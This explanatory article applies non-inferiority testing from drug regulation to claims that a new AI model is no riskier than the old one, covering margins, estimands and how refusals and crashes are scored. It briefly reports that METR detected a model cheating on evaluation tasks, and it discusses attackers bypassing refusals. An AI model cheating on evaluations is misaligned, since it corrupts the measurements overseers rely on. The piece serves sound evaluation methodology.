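# Non-inferiority testing as evidence that a new AI model is no riskier than the old one

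## What is a non-inferiority test, and why is "no significant difference" not enough?

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test for showing that something new is not worse than something already in use by more than a margin fixed in advance. Medical researchers developed it for clinical trials in which a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment already exists, so they must compare the new drug with the existing one. A company faces a similar problem when it replaces an AI language model and claims that the new model is no riskier than the old one. It is claiming that the two models do not differ in risk, or at least that the new one is not much riskier, and the significance tests that most people learn first are a poor way to support that claim.

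The evidence for such a claim comes from safety evaluations. A test case is one task that an evaluator gives the model, such as a request for help with a fraud. A scaffold is the software around the model that structures its prompts, tools and intermediate steps, such as the software that lets a coding agent open files and run commands. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark of attack prompts, the grader is a second language model, which gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Evaluators decide which scores count as failures, then divide the number of failures by the number of test cases to get the failure rate.

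In an invented example, an evaluator sends the same 1,000 requests to an old model, already in use, and to the new model that is to replace it. The old model fails on 50 requests (5%) and the new model on 55 (5.5%). Before the evaluation, the evaluator decided that the test must rule out an increase in the failure rate of 2 percentage points or more.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes safety evaluation as increasingly comparative, with teams choosing among candidate models and rerunning their tests when models update. Sometimes the difference is clear. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety evaluation for coding agents, compared two Qwen models on 812 combinations of task and scaffold. The older Qwen3.5-27B had compromised runs on 310 combinations where the newer Qwen3.8-27B had none in four runs, and the reverse happened on five. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations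 in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models from nine product families and their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios, and the rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. With 40 scenarios it is hard to tell a small rise from chance, and a developer whose model showed one might be tempted to report that there was no real difference.

### The hypotheses and the interval

Write d for the true difference in failure rate, new minus old, so that a positive value means the new model is worse, and M for the margin. The two hypotheses are:

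- Null hypothesis: d ≥ M. The new model is worse by the margin or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: d < M. The new model is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the same pair of hypotheses for drugs, with the null hypothesis that the new drug is inferior to the control by M or more. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the same logic to prediction models, with the null hypothesis that the candidate is unacceptably worse than the reference.

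The evaluator can't observe d directly and must estimate it from two samples of responses, so chance pushes the observed difference above or below the true one. The test therefore uses a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain d in about 95% of cases if the evaluator repeated the experiment many times. The interval would lie entirely above d in about 2.5% of cases and entirely below it in another 2.5%. If the upper limit of the interval is below the margin M, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and the new model passes.

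Suppose the new model is worse by exactly the margin. It can pass only if the whole interval falls below the true value, which happens in 2.5% of experiments. If the model is worse by more than the margin, the chance of passing is smaller. This one-sided 2.5% error rate is the maximum risk of passing a model that is unacceptably worse. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), recommends two-sided 95% intervals because they correspond to this error rate, even though only one end of the interval affects the verdict.

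The opposite mistake is to reject a new model that is no worse than the old one. The power of the test is the probability that such a model passes. Power rises with the number of test cases, so an evaluator with too few will reject many good models. A model that fails may therefore be dangerous, or the evaluation may have been too small to tell.

In the example the observed difference is 0.5 percentage points. If one treats the two sets of 1,000 responses as independent samples, the standard error (roughly, how far the observed difference tends to stray from the true one) is

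√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.055 × 0.945 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −1.5 to +2.5 points. Its upper limit is above the margin of 2, so the new model does not pass. The data are compatible with the new model failing less often than the old one, but also with it being worse by more than 2 points. The evaluator could reach the same result without an interval by dividing the gap between the margin and the observed difference by the standard error. This gives (2 − 0.5) / 1.0 = 1.5, which is below the required 1.96. Because both models faced the same 1,000 requests, a paired comparison, which matches their results request by request, would usually give a narrower interval.

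The figure of 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error rate, which researchers do not always use. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) examined 163 non-inferiority trials from five leading medical journals and found that about a third used a higher rate, including four that accepted the equivalent of a one-sided 10%. At 10%, the upper limit in the example would fall to about 1.8 points, and a model with the same 55 failures would pass. Evaluators have to fix the error rate, like the margin, before the test, because otherwise they could change the verdict by choosing a different rate afterwards.

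### Why a non-significant difference proves so little

An ordinary significance test starts from a different null hypothesis, that the two failure rates are equal. The evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the rates were equal, and by convention calls the difference significant when that probability is below 5%. For 50 failures against 55 it is about 62%, so a developer could truthfully write that the evaluation found no significant increase in unsafe responses. But the interval reaches past 2 points, so the results don't rule out a 2-point rise, which on a base of 5% would mean 40% more failures. Most readers would still take the developer's statement to mean that the new model is no worse.

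Medical statisticians have criticized this inference for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, judged the misreading of non-significant findings a far greater problem than the better-known error of mistaking statistical significance for clinical importance. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, repeated that a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to exclude an important one. The same issue of the journal contained examples of the error. In one, as Altman and Bland (2004) pointed out in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, a team declared surgical removal of the adenoids ineffective against further middle-ear infections, although their 95% confidence interval allowed for an absolute risk reduction of 18%. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*,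 still found misinterpretation of non-significant trial results to be common.

Computing research has the same weakness, and may be more exposed to it because so many papers claim to match an existing method with fewer resources. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns students that a non-significant p-value is consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power.

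This gives a developer who hopes to report "no worse" a reason to collect little data, because that is the easiest way to get a non-significant result. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 10%, double the old model's 5%. With 100 requests per model, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference nearly three times out of four. With 1,000 requests per model, it would miss it about once in a hundred. A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. With a margin of 2 percentage points and only 100 requests per model, the new model would pass less than one time in a hundred.

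The table below keeps the observed rates of the running example, 5% and 5.5%, and changes only the number of requests.

| Requests per model | Failures, old and new | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary significance test | Non-inferiority test, margin 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 and 11 | −3.9 to +4.9 | Not significant | Does not pass |
| 1,000 | 50 and 55 | −1.5 to +2.5 | Not significant | Does not pass |
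| 4,000 | 200 and 220 | −0.5 to +1.5 | Not significant | Passes |
| 40,000 | 2,000 and 2,200 | +0.2 to +0.8 | Significantly worse | Passes |

Anyone who reads "not significant" as "no worse" would clear the new model after 200 requests, when the data cannot rule out a near doubling of the failure rate. They would then object to it after 40,000 requests, when the data rule out a worsening of even 1 percentage point. A non-inferiority test gives the opposite verdicts. It does not pass the model on 200 requests because that sample is too small to pass any model, and it passes the model on 40,000 because the confidence interval is then narrow enough to exclude an unacceptable worsening.

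The two tests differ in who bears the burden of proof. Hothorn (2014), in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays*, distinguishes the "proof of hazard" from the "proof of safety". In a proof of hazard, investigators presume a substance is harmless unless the data show harm, and they limit the rate of false alarms, which chiefly protects the manufacturer. In a proof of safety, they presume an unacceptable harm until the data rule it out, and they limit the rate of false reassurance, which protects everyone else. Hothorn calls the proof of hazard inadequate for toxicology but notes that toxicologists almost always use it, even though their studies aim to prove a substance harmless. A developer who offers "no significant increase" as evidence of safety is likewise using a proof of hazard to argue for safety.

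### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

A superiority test uses the same confidence interval as a non-inferiority test but a different boundary. It tests whether the new model is safer, so the whole interval for the new model's risk minus the old model's must lie below zero. This is more than the claim "no riskier" requires, and a new model exactly as safe as the old one would fail the test 97.5% of the time.

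An equivalence test requires the two models to be similar in both directions, so the interval must lie entirely between −M and +M. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. To establish equivalence, the tests must reject both the hypothesis that the new model is worse by M or more and the hypothesis that it is better by M or more. Krishnamachari gives the example of a lightweight job scheduler whose average delay differs from a heavier one's by between −1.1% and +1.4%, within a margin of 2% either way. Equivalence suits a claim that two things are interchangeable, but it is the wrong standard for safety because a large improvement would count against the new model. If the new model in the running example had failed on only 20 requests, the interval would run from −4.6 to −1.4 points. The new model would plainly be safer than the old one, but it would fail the equivalence test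 because the interval extends below −2.

A non-inferiority test uses only the upper boundary of an equivalence test. The FDA describes the interest as one-sided, because a new drug that is better than the control is at least non-inferior, although it is not equivalent.

An interval can lie in several positions relative to zero and the margin. *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006), which extends the CONSORT reporting standards for clinical trials to this design, contains a standard diagram of these positions. Aberegg and colleagues used the diagram to sort 182 published comparisons. The table gives their counts, where positive differences mean that the new treatment did worse.

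| Position of the 95% interval | Reading | Comparisons in Aberegg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | Superior, and therefore non-inferior | 28 |
| Contains zero, upper limit below the margin | Non-inferior | 113 |
| Entirely between zero and the margin | Non-inferior, though statistically worse | 3 |
| Contains both zero and the margin | Inconclusive | 19 |
| Entirely above zero, contains the margin | Inconclusive, though statistically worse | 15 |
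| Entirely above the margin | Inferior | 4 |

The running example belongs in the fourth row. In the third row, the new treatment is both significantly worse and non-inferior. Both can be true because the first means that a difference exists and the second means that the difference is smaller than the margin. One of the three trials in that row compared radiotherapy aimed at part of the breast with radiotherapy of the whole breast. Local recurrence of the cancer was 0.7 percentage points higher with the targeted treatment, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.4 points and a margin of 2.5. With 40,000 requests per model, the new model in the running example would move to the third row. It would pass the test, and its developer could accurately say that it is riskier by less than 2 points, but not that it is "no riskier".

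Aberegg and colleagues regard the conventional labels as biased in favour of new treatments, and their counts lend this some support. A significant result in favour of the new treatment is always labelled "superior", but only four of the 22 significant results against it were labelled "inferior". The rest were labelled non-inferior or inconclusive. In the most extreme case, antibiotics for appendicitis failed 27 percentage points more often than surgery, with an interval from about 22 to 33 points. The margin of 24 points lay inside that interval, so the result was formally "inconclusive". The fault lies more in the labels than in the test, because the intervals in both the non-inferior and the inconclusive trials showed that the new treatment was worse. The developer of a new AI model can easily avoid this problem by publishing the interval next to the verdict and saying outright when all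 of it lies above zero.

A pass supports the claim "no riskier" only if the evaluator has also justified the margin, the test has assay sensitivity (the ability to show a difference between the models if one exists), and someone keeps the small losses that each test permits from adding up over repeated comparisons. The evaluator must also set the margin before seeing the data. Drug companies sometimes try to rescue a failed superiority trial by announcing that the aim was non-inferiority all along. The European Medicines Agency considers this switch rarely acceptable, partly because a company that chooses the margin afterwards can fit it to the result. In the running example, the upper limit was about 2.5 points, so a developer who had seen it could declare a margin of 3 and pass.

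## How have medical regulators tested whether a treatment is no riskier?

Drug regulators use non-inferiority tests mostly to find out whether a drug works, and only sometimes whether it is dangerous. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline distinguishes three aims for such a test, and passing means something different for each.

A non-inferiority trial typically aims to show that a new drug is better than a placebo, even though nobody in the trial received a placebo. The FDA calls this absolute efficacy. The company compares the new drug with an existing one, then uses older trials of the existing drug against placebo to infer how the new drug would have done. A new drug can pass while being clearly less effective than the existing one. The FDA says in its 2016 guidance that a pass shows that the new drug is effective, but not that it is as effective as the existing drug, or even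 nearly so.

Relative efficacy is a stricter aim, because the company must show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a clinically acceptable amount. Regulators commonly expect this when losing part of the existing drug's effect could cause serious, long-term or irreversible harm.

The remaining aim, non-inferior safety, is the closest to a claim about AI risk. The company must show that the new drug does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. It can compare the drug with another drug, a placebo or no treatment, but the agency is most interested in a comparison with the best treatment available. By that standard, an evaluator would compare a new AI model with the safest suitable model in use, which may not be its predecessor. The agency also warns that passing this test does not guarantee a favourable decision, because regulators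 still weigh all the benefits against all the risks.

The *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* has separate sections on choosing a margin for absolute efficacy and for relative efficacy, but none on choosing one for safety. For safety margins, it calls only for a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The public consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency's website still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

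The introduction to the FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials says that it gives no recommendations for using these designs to evaluate a drug's safety. An AI developer can use the guidance's hypotheses and confidence interval, since these work for any outcome, but cannot cite it as a regulator's endorsement of non-inferiority tests for safety. The main regulatory precedent for such tests is an earlier FDA policy on diabetes drugs.

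### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes largely based on HbA1c, a blood measurement that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. Large trials have shown that lowering glucose reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes. The FDA therefore accepts HbA1c as a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients, but not for heart attacks and strokes. By 2008 there was reason to fear that a drug could lower glucose and still harm the heart.

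An FDA background document (2018) lists the findings that caused the alarm. In five pooled trials of the drug muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients who took it died or had a heart attack or stroke (1.5%), compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups (0.7%). An analysis of 42 trials suggested that another drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. In a trial of intensive glucose lowering, 257 patients died under the intensive treatment and 203 under the standard one.

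The usual trials were too small and too short to settle such questions. Companies recruited fairly healthy patients, often excluded those with recent heart disease, and relied on each investigator to report heart problems. When the FDA reviewed three new drugs around this time, it found only 40 cardiovascular events in the whole development program for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. With so few events, a company could easily have reported "no significant increase".

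In December 2008 the FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus*, a guidance that applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not anyone had seen a warning sign. It expressed risk as a ratio, the risk on the new drug divided by the risk in the control group, so that 1 means equal risk and 1.3 means 30% more. The FDA then set two limits:

- Before applying for approval, the company should show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was below 1.8.
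- If the upper limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary.

The FDA also told companies to include older and sicker patients, and expected trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, perhaps two years or more. An independent committee was to decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The FDA said that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit fell below 1.8, because the drug would then be significantly worse than the control.

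In the running example, the new model has 55 failures against the old model's 50. The ratio is 1.1, with a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.60 for independent samples. The upper end of that interval is below the limit of 1.8 but above the limit of 1.3, so under this rule the developer could release the new model but would have to give the regulator a larger comparison afterwards. A two-stage rule is a compromise between speed and certainty, since ruling out a ratio of 1.3 takes about five times as many events as ruling out 1.8.

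### What the trials found

Companies met the first limit in several ways. For dapagliflozin, the company pooled its existing trials, which together had 178 events and gave an upper limit of 1.09. For canagliflozin, the earlier trials supplied only 40 events, so the company added 161 from an interim look at a large ongoing trial. For semaglutide, the company ran a separate trial of 3,297 patients designed to exclude a ratio of 1.8.

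By October 2018 the FDA had enough results to ask outside advisers whether the policy still made sense. The table below gives the figures from that meeting's slides, published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). The main endpoint combined deaths from cardiovascular causes, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes; ELIXA and TECOS also counted hospital admissions for unstable angina. The hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in the two groups had a first event, and a value above 1 means patients on the drug did worse.

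| Trial | Drug | Patients | Events | Hazard ratio and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) |
| ELIXA | Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 1,690 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) |
| EXSCEL | Exenatide | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
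| EMPA-REG OUTCOME | Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| LEADER | Liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |
| CANVAS (two trials) | Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) |
| SUSTAIN-6 | Semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |

Every drug passed easily. The highest upper limit was 1.17, even though EXAMINE used a wider 98% interval. Four of the intervals were entirely below 1, so those drugs reduced the risk. The FDA had demanded the tests in order to rule out harm, but it later approved some of the drugs for a new purpose. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, in *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, names empagliflozin and liraglutide as drugs approved to reduce cardiovascular death.

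These trials compared a new drug with a placebo, whereas an AI developer needs to compare a new model with the old one. Patients took the drug or the placebo on top of their usual care, and their doctors could adjust most of their other diabetes drugs. A pass meant that adding the new drug did not raise the risk by 30% or more. It did not mean that the drug was as safe as whichever older drug a doctor would otherwise have prescribed.

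### Saxagliptin and heart failure

The SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial shows that a drug can pass such a test convincingly and still have a safety problem. Researchers randomly assigned 16,492 people with type 2 diabetes to saxagliptin or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. On average, the patients were 65 years old and had had diabetes for 12 years. Nearly 80% had established cardiovascular disease, and the rest had several risk factors for it. The median follow-up was 2.1 years.

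The combined endpoint occurred in 613 of 8,280 patients on saxagliptin and 609 of 8,212 on placebo, or 7.4% of each group. The upper limit of 1.12 was far below the FDA's limit of 1.3. But 289 patients on saxagliptin (3.5%) were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo (2.8%), a hazard ratio of 1.27 with an interval from 1.07 to 1.51. Saxagliptin would not have passed if the FDA had also applied its limit of 1.3 to heart failure.

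The combined endpoint missed this because it did not include admission for heart failure. The FDA had said the endpoint should cover cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and had allowed companies to add other events, but it did not mention heart failure. The earlier, smaller trials of saxagliptin had shown no sign of this risk either.

The finding is open to some doubt. The FDA calls the increase "nominally" significant, which in statistics means that the analysis was not corrected for the number of outcomes examined. A trial that examines many outcomes will find some differences by chance. EXAMINE, which tested a drug of the same class, partly supports the finding. In that trial, 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, a ratio of 1.19. The interval ran from 0.90 to 1.58, so the result is compatible with no increase, but also with a larger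 increase than SAVOR-TIMI 53 found. EXAMINE was shorter, and the FDA says it does not know whether longer follow-up would have produced a clearer result.

A combined endpoint can also conceal differences among the outcomes it includes. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38% compared with placebo, but non-fatal strokes were 24% more frequent. The increase in strokes may have been due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.92 to 1.67, but a reader who saw only the combined ratio of 0.86 would not have known about it. Similarly, an AI model's overall failure rate may stay level while the model becomes safer on requests about fraud and more dangerous on requests about weapons.

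Other trials in the series also found harms. In SUSTAIN-6, 50 patients on semaglutide developed complications of diabetic eye disease, compared with 29 on placebo. In CANVAS, patients on canagliflozin had more lower-limb amputations. Both drugs passed the cardiovascular test. Neither problem had shown up in their phase 3 trials, the main trials of whether they lowered glucose.

### The cost, and the end of the rule

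The nine results in the table were expensive to obtain and rest on about 87,000 patients. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*, a review of cheaper ways to run trials, says that cardiovascular trials generally cost over $50 million, and that one trial with more than 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly $250 million, including more than $56 million for monitoring. Even at $50 million each, nine trials would cost $450 million.

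In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. It did so mainly because no trial had found an increased risk of the events the rule targeted, and some had found a reduced risk. The FDA's advisers had also stressed in 2018 that a drug should need a trial after approval only if its own data showed a warning sign. They wanted cardiovascular safety data to cover more than heart attacks, strokes and similar events, a change that would capture problems like the one with saxagliptin.

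The draft drops the ratio that every drug had to rule out and instead recommends a minimum amount of experience with the drug before approval: at least 4,000 patient-years in the main trials, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients should have kidney disease, have cardiovascular disease or be over 65. Independent experts still review cardiovascular events, and the FDA may still ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful increase in risk if a specific concern arises.

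The trials required by the 2008 rule were useful even though no drug failed. They revealed benefits and side effects that the older programs had missed, and no one could have known in advance that every drug would pass. The rule may also have deterred companies from pursuing riskier drugs, although the results of the drugs that remained cannot show this. The FDA stopped requiring the test for every drug after ten years of consistent results within classes of related drugs. An AI developer that wanted to relax its own testing would need a similar record, and would have to explain why results for earlier models should carry over to a new one trained differently.

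### What a comparison of two AI models usually lacks

Regulators could rely on the diabetes trials because researchers had randomly assigned people to treatments, which made the groups alike apart from the drug and chance, and then counted what happened to them. A comparison of two AI models can do better in one respect, because both models can answer the same requests, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. But usually no real user receives the responses, so the evaluator counts unsafe responses without learning whether they would have led to a fraud, an injury or no harm.

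A failure rate is therefore a surrogate, like HbA1c in diabetes. According to the slides published with Chong's remarks, a surrogate can be valid for one important outcome but not for another. HbA1c predicts damage to small blood vessels but is little guide to whether a drug will cause a heart attack. Similarly, a lower rate of unsafe answers to requests for help with fraud might predict less fraud, but someone would have to show that it does, and a developer could infer little from it about other kinds of harm.

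The other gap is the length of follow-up. The diabetes trials followed patients for 1.5 to 3.8 years on average, long enough for eye disease and heart failure to develop. A safety evaluation typically ends when the model has answered or finished its task, so it would not detect harm that builds up over months of use, such as a user's growing reliance on bad advice.

Researchers can run trials of this kind on AI systems. In the Swedish MASAI trial, they randomly assigned women attending breast screening to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual method of two radiologists. The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round. These include cancers that were visible on the mammogram but that the readers missed, so the endpoint captures harm to the patient and not just disagreement between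 readers. The researchers had to wait for these cancers to appear. The trial compared AI-supported reading with human reading, and its result would not automatically extend to the next version of the software.

The developer of a general-purpose model could copy the two stages of the FDA's rule, with a looser limit for test cases before release and a tighter one for real use afterwards. It could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for a few months and compare the harms in the two groups. These harms would be harder to count than heart attacks, which hospitals record, because a developer usually sees only the conversation and not what the user did next.

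## What exactly must be compared before a new model can be called no riskier?

A reader can't tell from the counts in the running example, 55 failures against 50, whether the content filters were on, what kind of user the requests represent, or how the evaluator handled a request that got no answer. Two developers could make different choices on these points and publish the same counts, but their claims would be different.

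Drug researchers define the comparison with an estimand, the exact quantity that a trial is supposed to estimate. The framework comes from *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for drug regulators. An estimand specifies the treatments, the population of patients, the outcome for each patient, and the summary measure that compares the groups. It also covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists, as when a patient stops taking the drug. Researchers should define the estimand before designing the trial, and the ICH warns them not to let the data collection or the method of analysis determine it.

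### The systems and the requests

For an AI model, the treatment is everything that shapes the response. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) uses "model" for a system that may include a search engine, monitors or content filters. It distinguishes a pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, from the post-mitigation model that the public normally uses. Comparing the old and new models post-mitigation shows whether ordinary users will get more unsafe responses, while comparing them pre-mitigation shows what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards. If the evaluator tests the old model without its filters and the new one with them, the difference mostly reflects the filters.

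The scaffold, the tools and the reasoning budget (how much computation a model may spend before it answers) are part of the treatment too. Testing both models with identical settings isolates the effect of the model, while testing each with the settings it ships with shows what customers will experience. If only the new model can search the web once deployed, a test without web access misses one way it might be more dangerous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human participants, recommends fixing the model version and treating a result as evidence about one specific configuration. A developer who changes the filters a month after the test therefore has no result for the new configuration.

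The population consists of the requests the claim is about and the people who send them. The European Medicines Agency separates the target population from the patients who enter a trial, and an evaluator needs the same distinction. The target might be every request for help with fraud that users send in a year, while the 1,000 test requests might be prompts that a few researchers wrote in a week. Some users ask once and give up, while an attacker may rephrase the request twenty times or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on isolated, single-turn interactions. Passing one of these single-turn benchmarks would not show how a model responds to a persistent attacker.

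The summary measure must be on the same scale as the margin. A margin of 2 percentage points requires a difference between failure rates, while a limit like the FDA's 1.3 requires a ratio.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An evaluator can choose among three kinds of outcome: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the harm that follows when people use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define a propensity as a systematic tendency to behave in a particular way, such as flattering users or taking risks. They criticize tests of propensity for often confusing it with capability or with the mechanisms that make a model refuse.

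A failure rate can hide that mixture. Suppose the old model tries to help with 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests and gives usable help on 50 of them. The new model tries on only 60 but gives usable help on 55. Their failure rates are nearly equal, but the new model refuses more often and is far more capable. If an attacker bypassed both models' refusals, and each model kept its success rate on the requests it had refused, the old model would give usable help on 500 requests and the new one on about 917.

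A capability test alone would mislead in the other direction, because it would make the new model look much more dangerous even in the hands of users who never get past its refusals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing propensities as well as capabilities to judge how likely harm is, and warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, assesses both capabilities and propensities, but its only propensity test concerns honesty.

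A propensity score is also a problem for a one-sided test, because a weaker tendency is not always safer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. Their formula therefore predicts likely success only when the tendency lies within a band. For a non-inferiority test, it is simpler to count the unsafe responses that a tendency produces, because more of those is always worse.

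### Refusals, crashes and other interruptions

Benchmarks differ in how they score a refusal, partly because they measure different things. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of hacking ability, reran the six refusals among its 648 runs and did not count them as failures of capability. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks, counts a refusal as a failure by default, but a second scoring counts it as a pass in two categories where refusing is the safe response. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counts three empty responses as safe refusals and excludes responses with disputed labels from the failure rate.

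Some apparent refusals are actually server failures. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The researchers later withdrew the figure because they had mistaken capacity failures on the provider's servers for refusals. In a safety comparison, the same mistake would make a model look safer because its servers were busy during the test.

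ICH describes five strategies for dealing with intercurrent events. The examples in the last column adapt them to AI.

| Strategy | What researchers count | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The eventual outcome, whether or not the event occurred | The model refuses, the user rephrases, and the evaluator grades the answer that the user finally gets |
| Hypothetical | The outcome if the event had not occurred | The evaluator reruns a request after a server crash |
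| Composite variable | The event itself, as part of the outcome | A refusal counts as a safe result |
| While on treatment | What happened before the event | An agent runs out of time, and the evaluator counts its unsafe actions up to that point |
| Principal stratum | Outcomes only in cases where the event would not occur, or only where it would | The evaluator compares the models only on requests that both would complete |

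How to count a stopped run depends on why it stopped. If a filter blocks the response and the same filter will protect real users, the evaluator can fairly count the result as safe. If the evaluator's own server crashes, the evaluator should rerun the request, because that crash won't protect real users.

Suppose the test server runs out of memory on 40 of the new model's 1,000 requests. Had those runs finished, 20 would have produced unsafe responses, and the new model's total would again have been 55. The old model finishes every run, and 12 of its 50 unsafe responses are to those same 40 requests. The table treats the two sets of responses as independent samples, as before.

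| What the evaluator does with the 40 runs | Old model's failures | New model's failures | 95% interval, in points | Verdict at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns them until they finish | 50 of 1,000 | 55 of 1,000 | −1.5 to +2.5 | Does not pass |
| Counts them as safe | 50 of 1,000 | 35 of 1,000 | −3.3 to +0.3 | Passes |
| Drops them for the new model only | 50 of 1,000 | 35 of 960 | −3.2 to +0.4 | Passes |
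| Drops those requests for both models | 38 of 960 | 35 of 960 | −2.0 to +1.4 | Passes |
| Counts them as unsafe | 50 of 1,000 | 75 of 1,000 | +0.4 to +4.6 | Does not pass |

Dropping the crashed requests for both models removes exactly the requests that gave the new model trouble. If the evaluator cannot rerun them, ICH's tipping-point analysis can show how many of the missing responses would have to be unsafe to change the result. Here the new model passes as long as no more than 15 of the 40 missing responses would have been unsafe. That is a safe assumption if the crashes were random, because only about 4% of the model's finished responses were unsafe, but not if the server tends to crash on long, detailed answers. ICH also asks researchers to report how often each event occurred in each group, and readers should be suspicious when one model has 40 crashes and the other has none.

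Treatment policy can hide a difference between two drugs because, as the European Medicines Agency notes, patients on the weaker one may take more additional medicine. The agency rules this strategy out when patients switch to the comparison drug. Similarly, an AI product might send a request to the old model whenever the new one times out. If the evaluator counts those answers as the new model's, part of the test compares the old model with itself. If customers will permanently have the same fallback, it belongs in the definition of the treatment, and the result then applies to the combined product.

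The way an evaluation scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task would take a skilled person if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to Research & Development World, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

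### From failure rate to harm

A simple formula connects the failure rate to the harm that follows in use:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average severity of a failure.

The table applies it to an old and a new model with identical failure rates. A "use" is a request of the kind tested, and severity is scaled so that the old model's average failure is 1.

| | Uses per month | Failure rate | Severity | Expected harm |
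|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 5% | 1 | 50,000 |
| New model, same use and severity | 1 million | 5% | 1 | 50,000 |
| New model, used twice as much | 2 million | 5% | 1 | 100,000 |
| New model, used twice as much, with failures 1.5 times as severe | 2 million | 5% | 1.5 | 150,000 |

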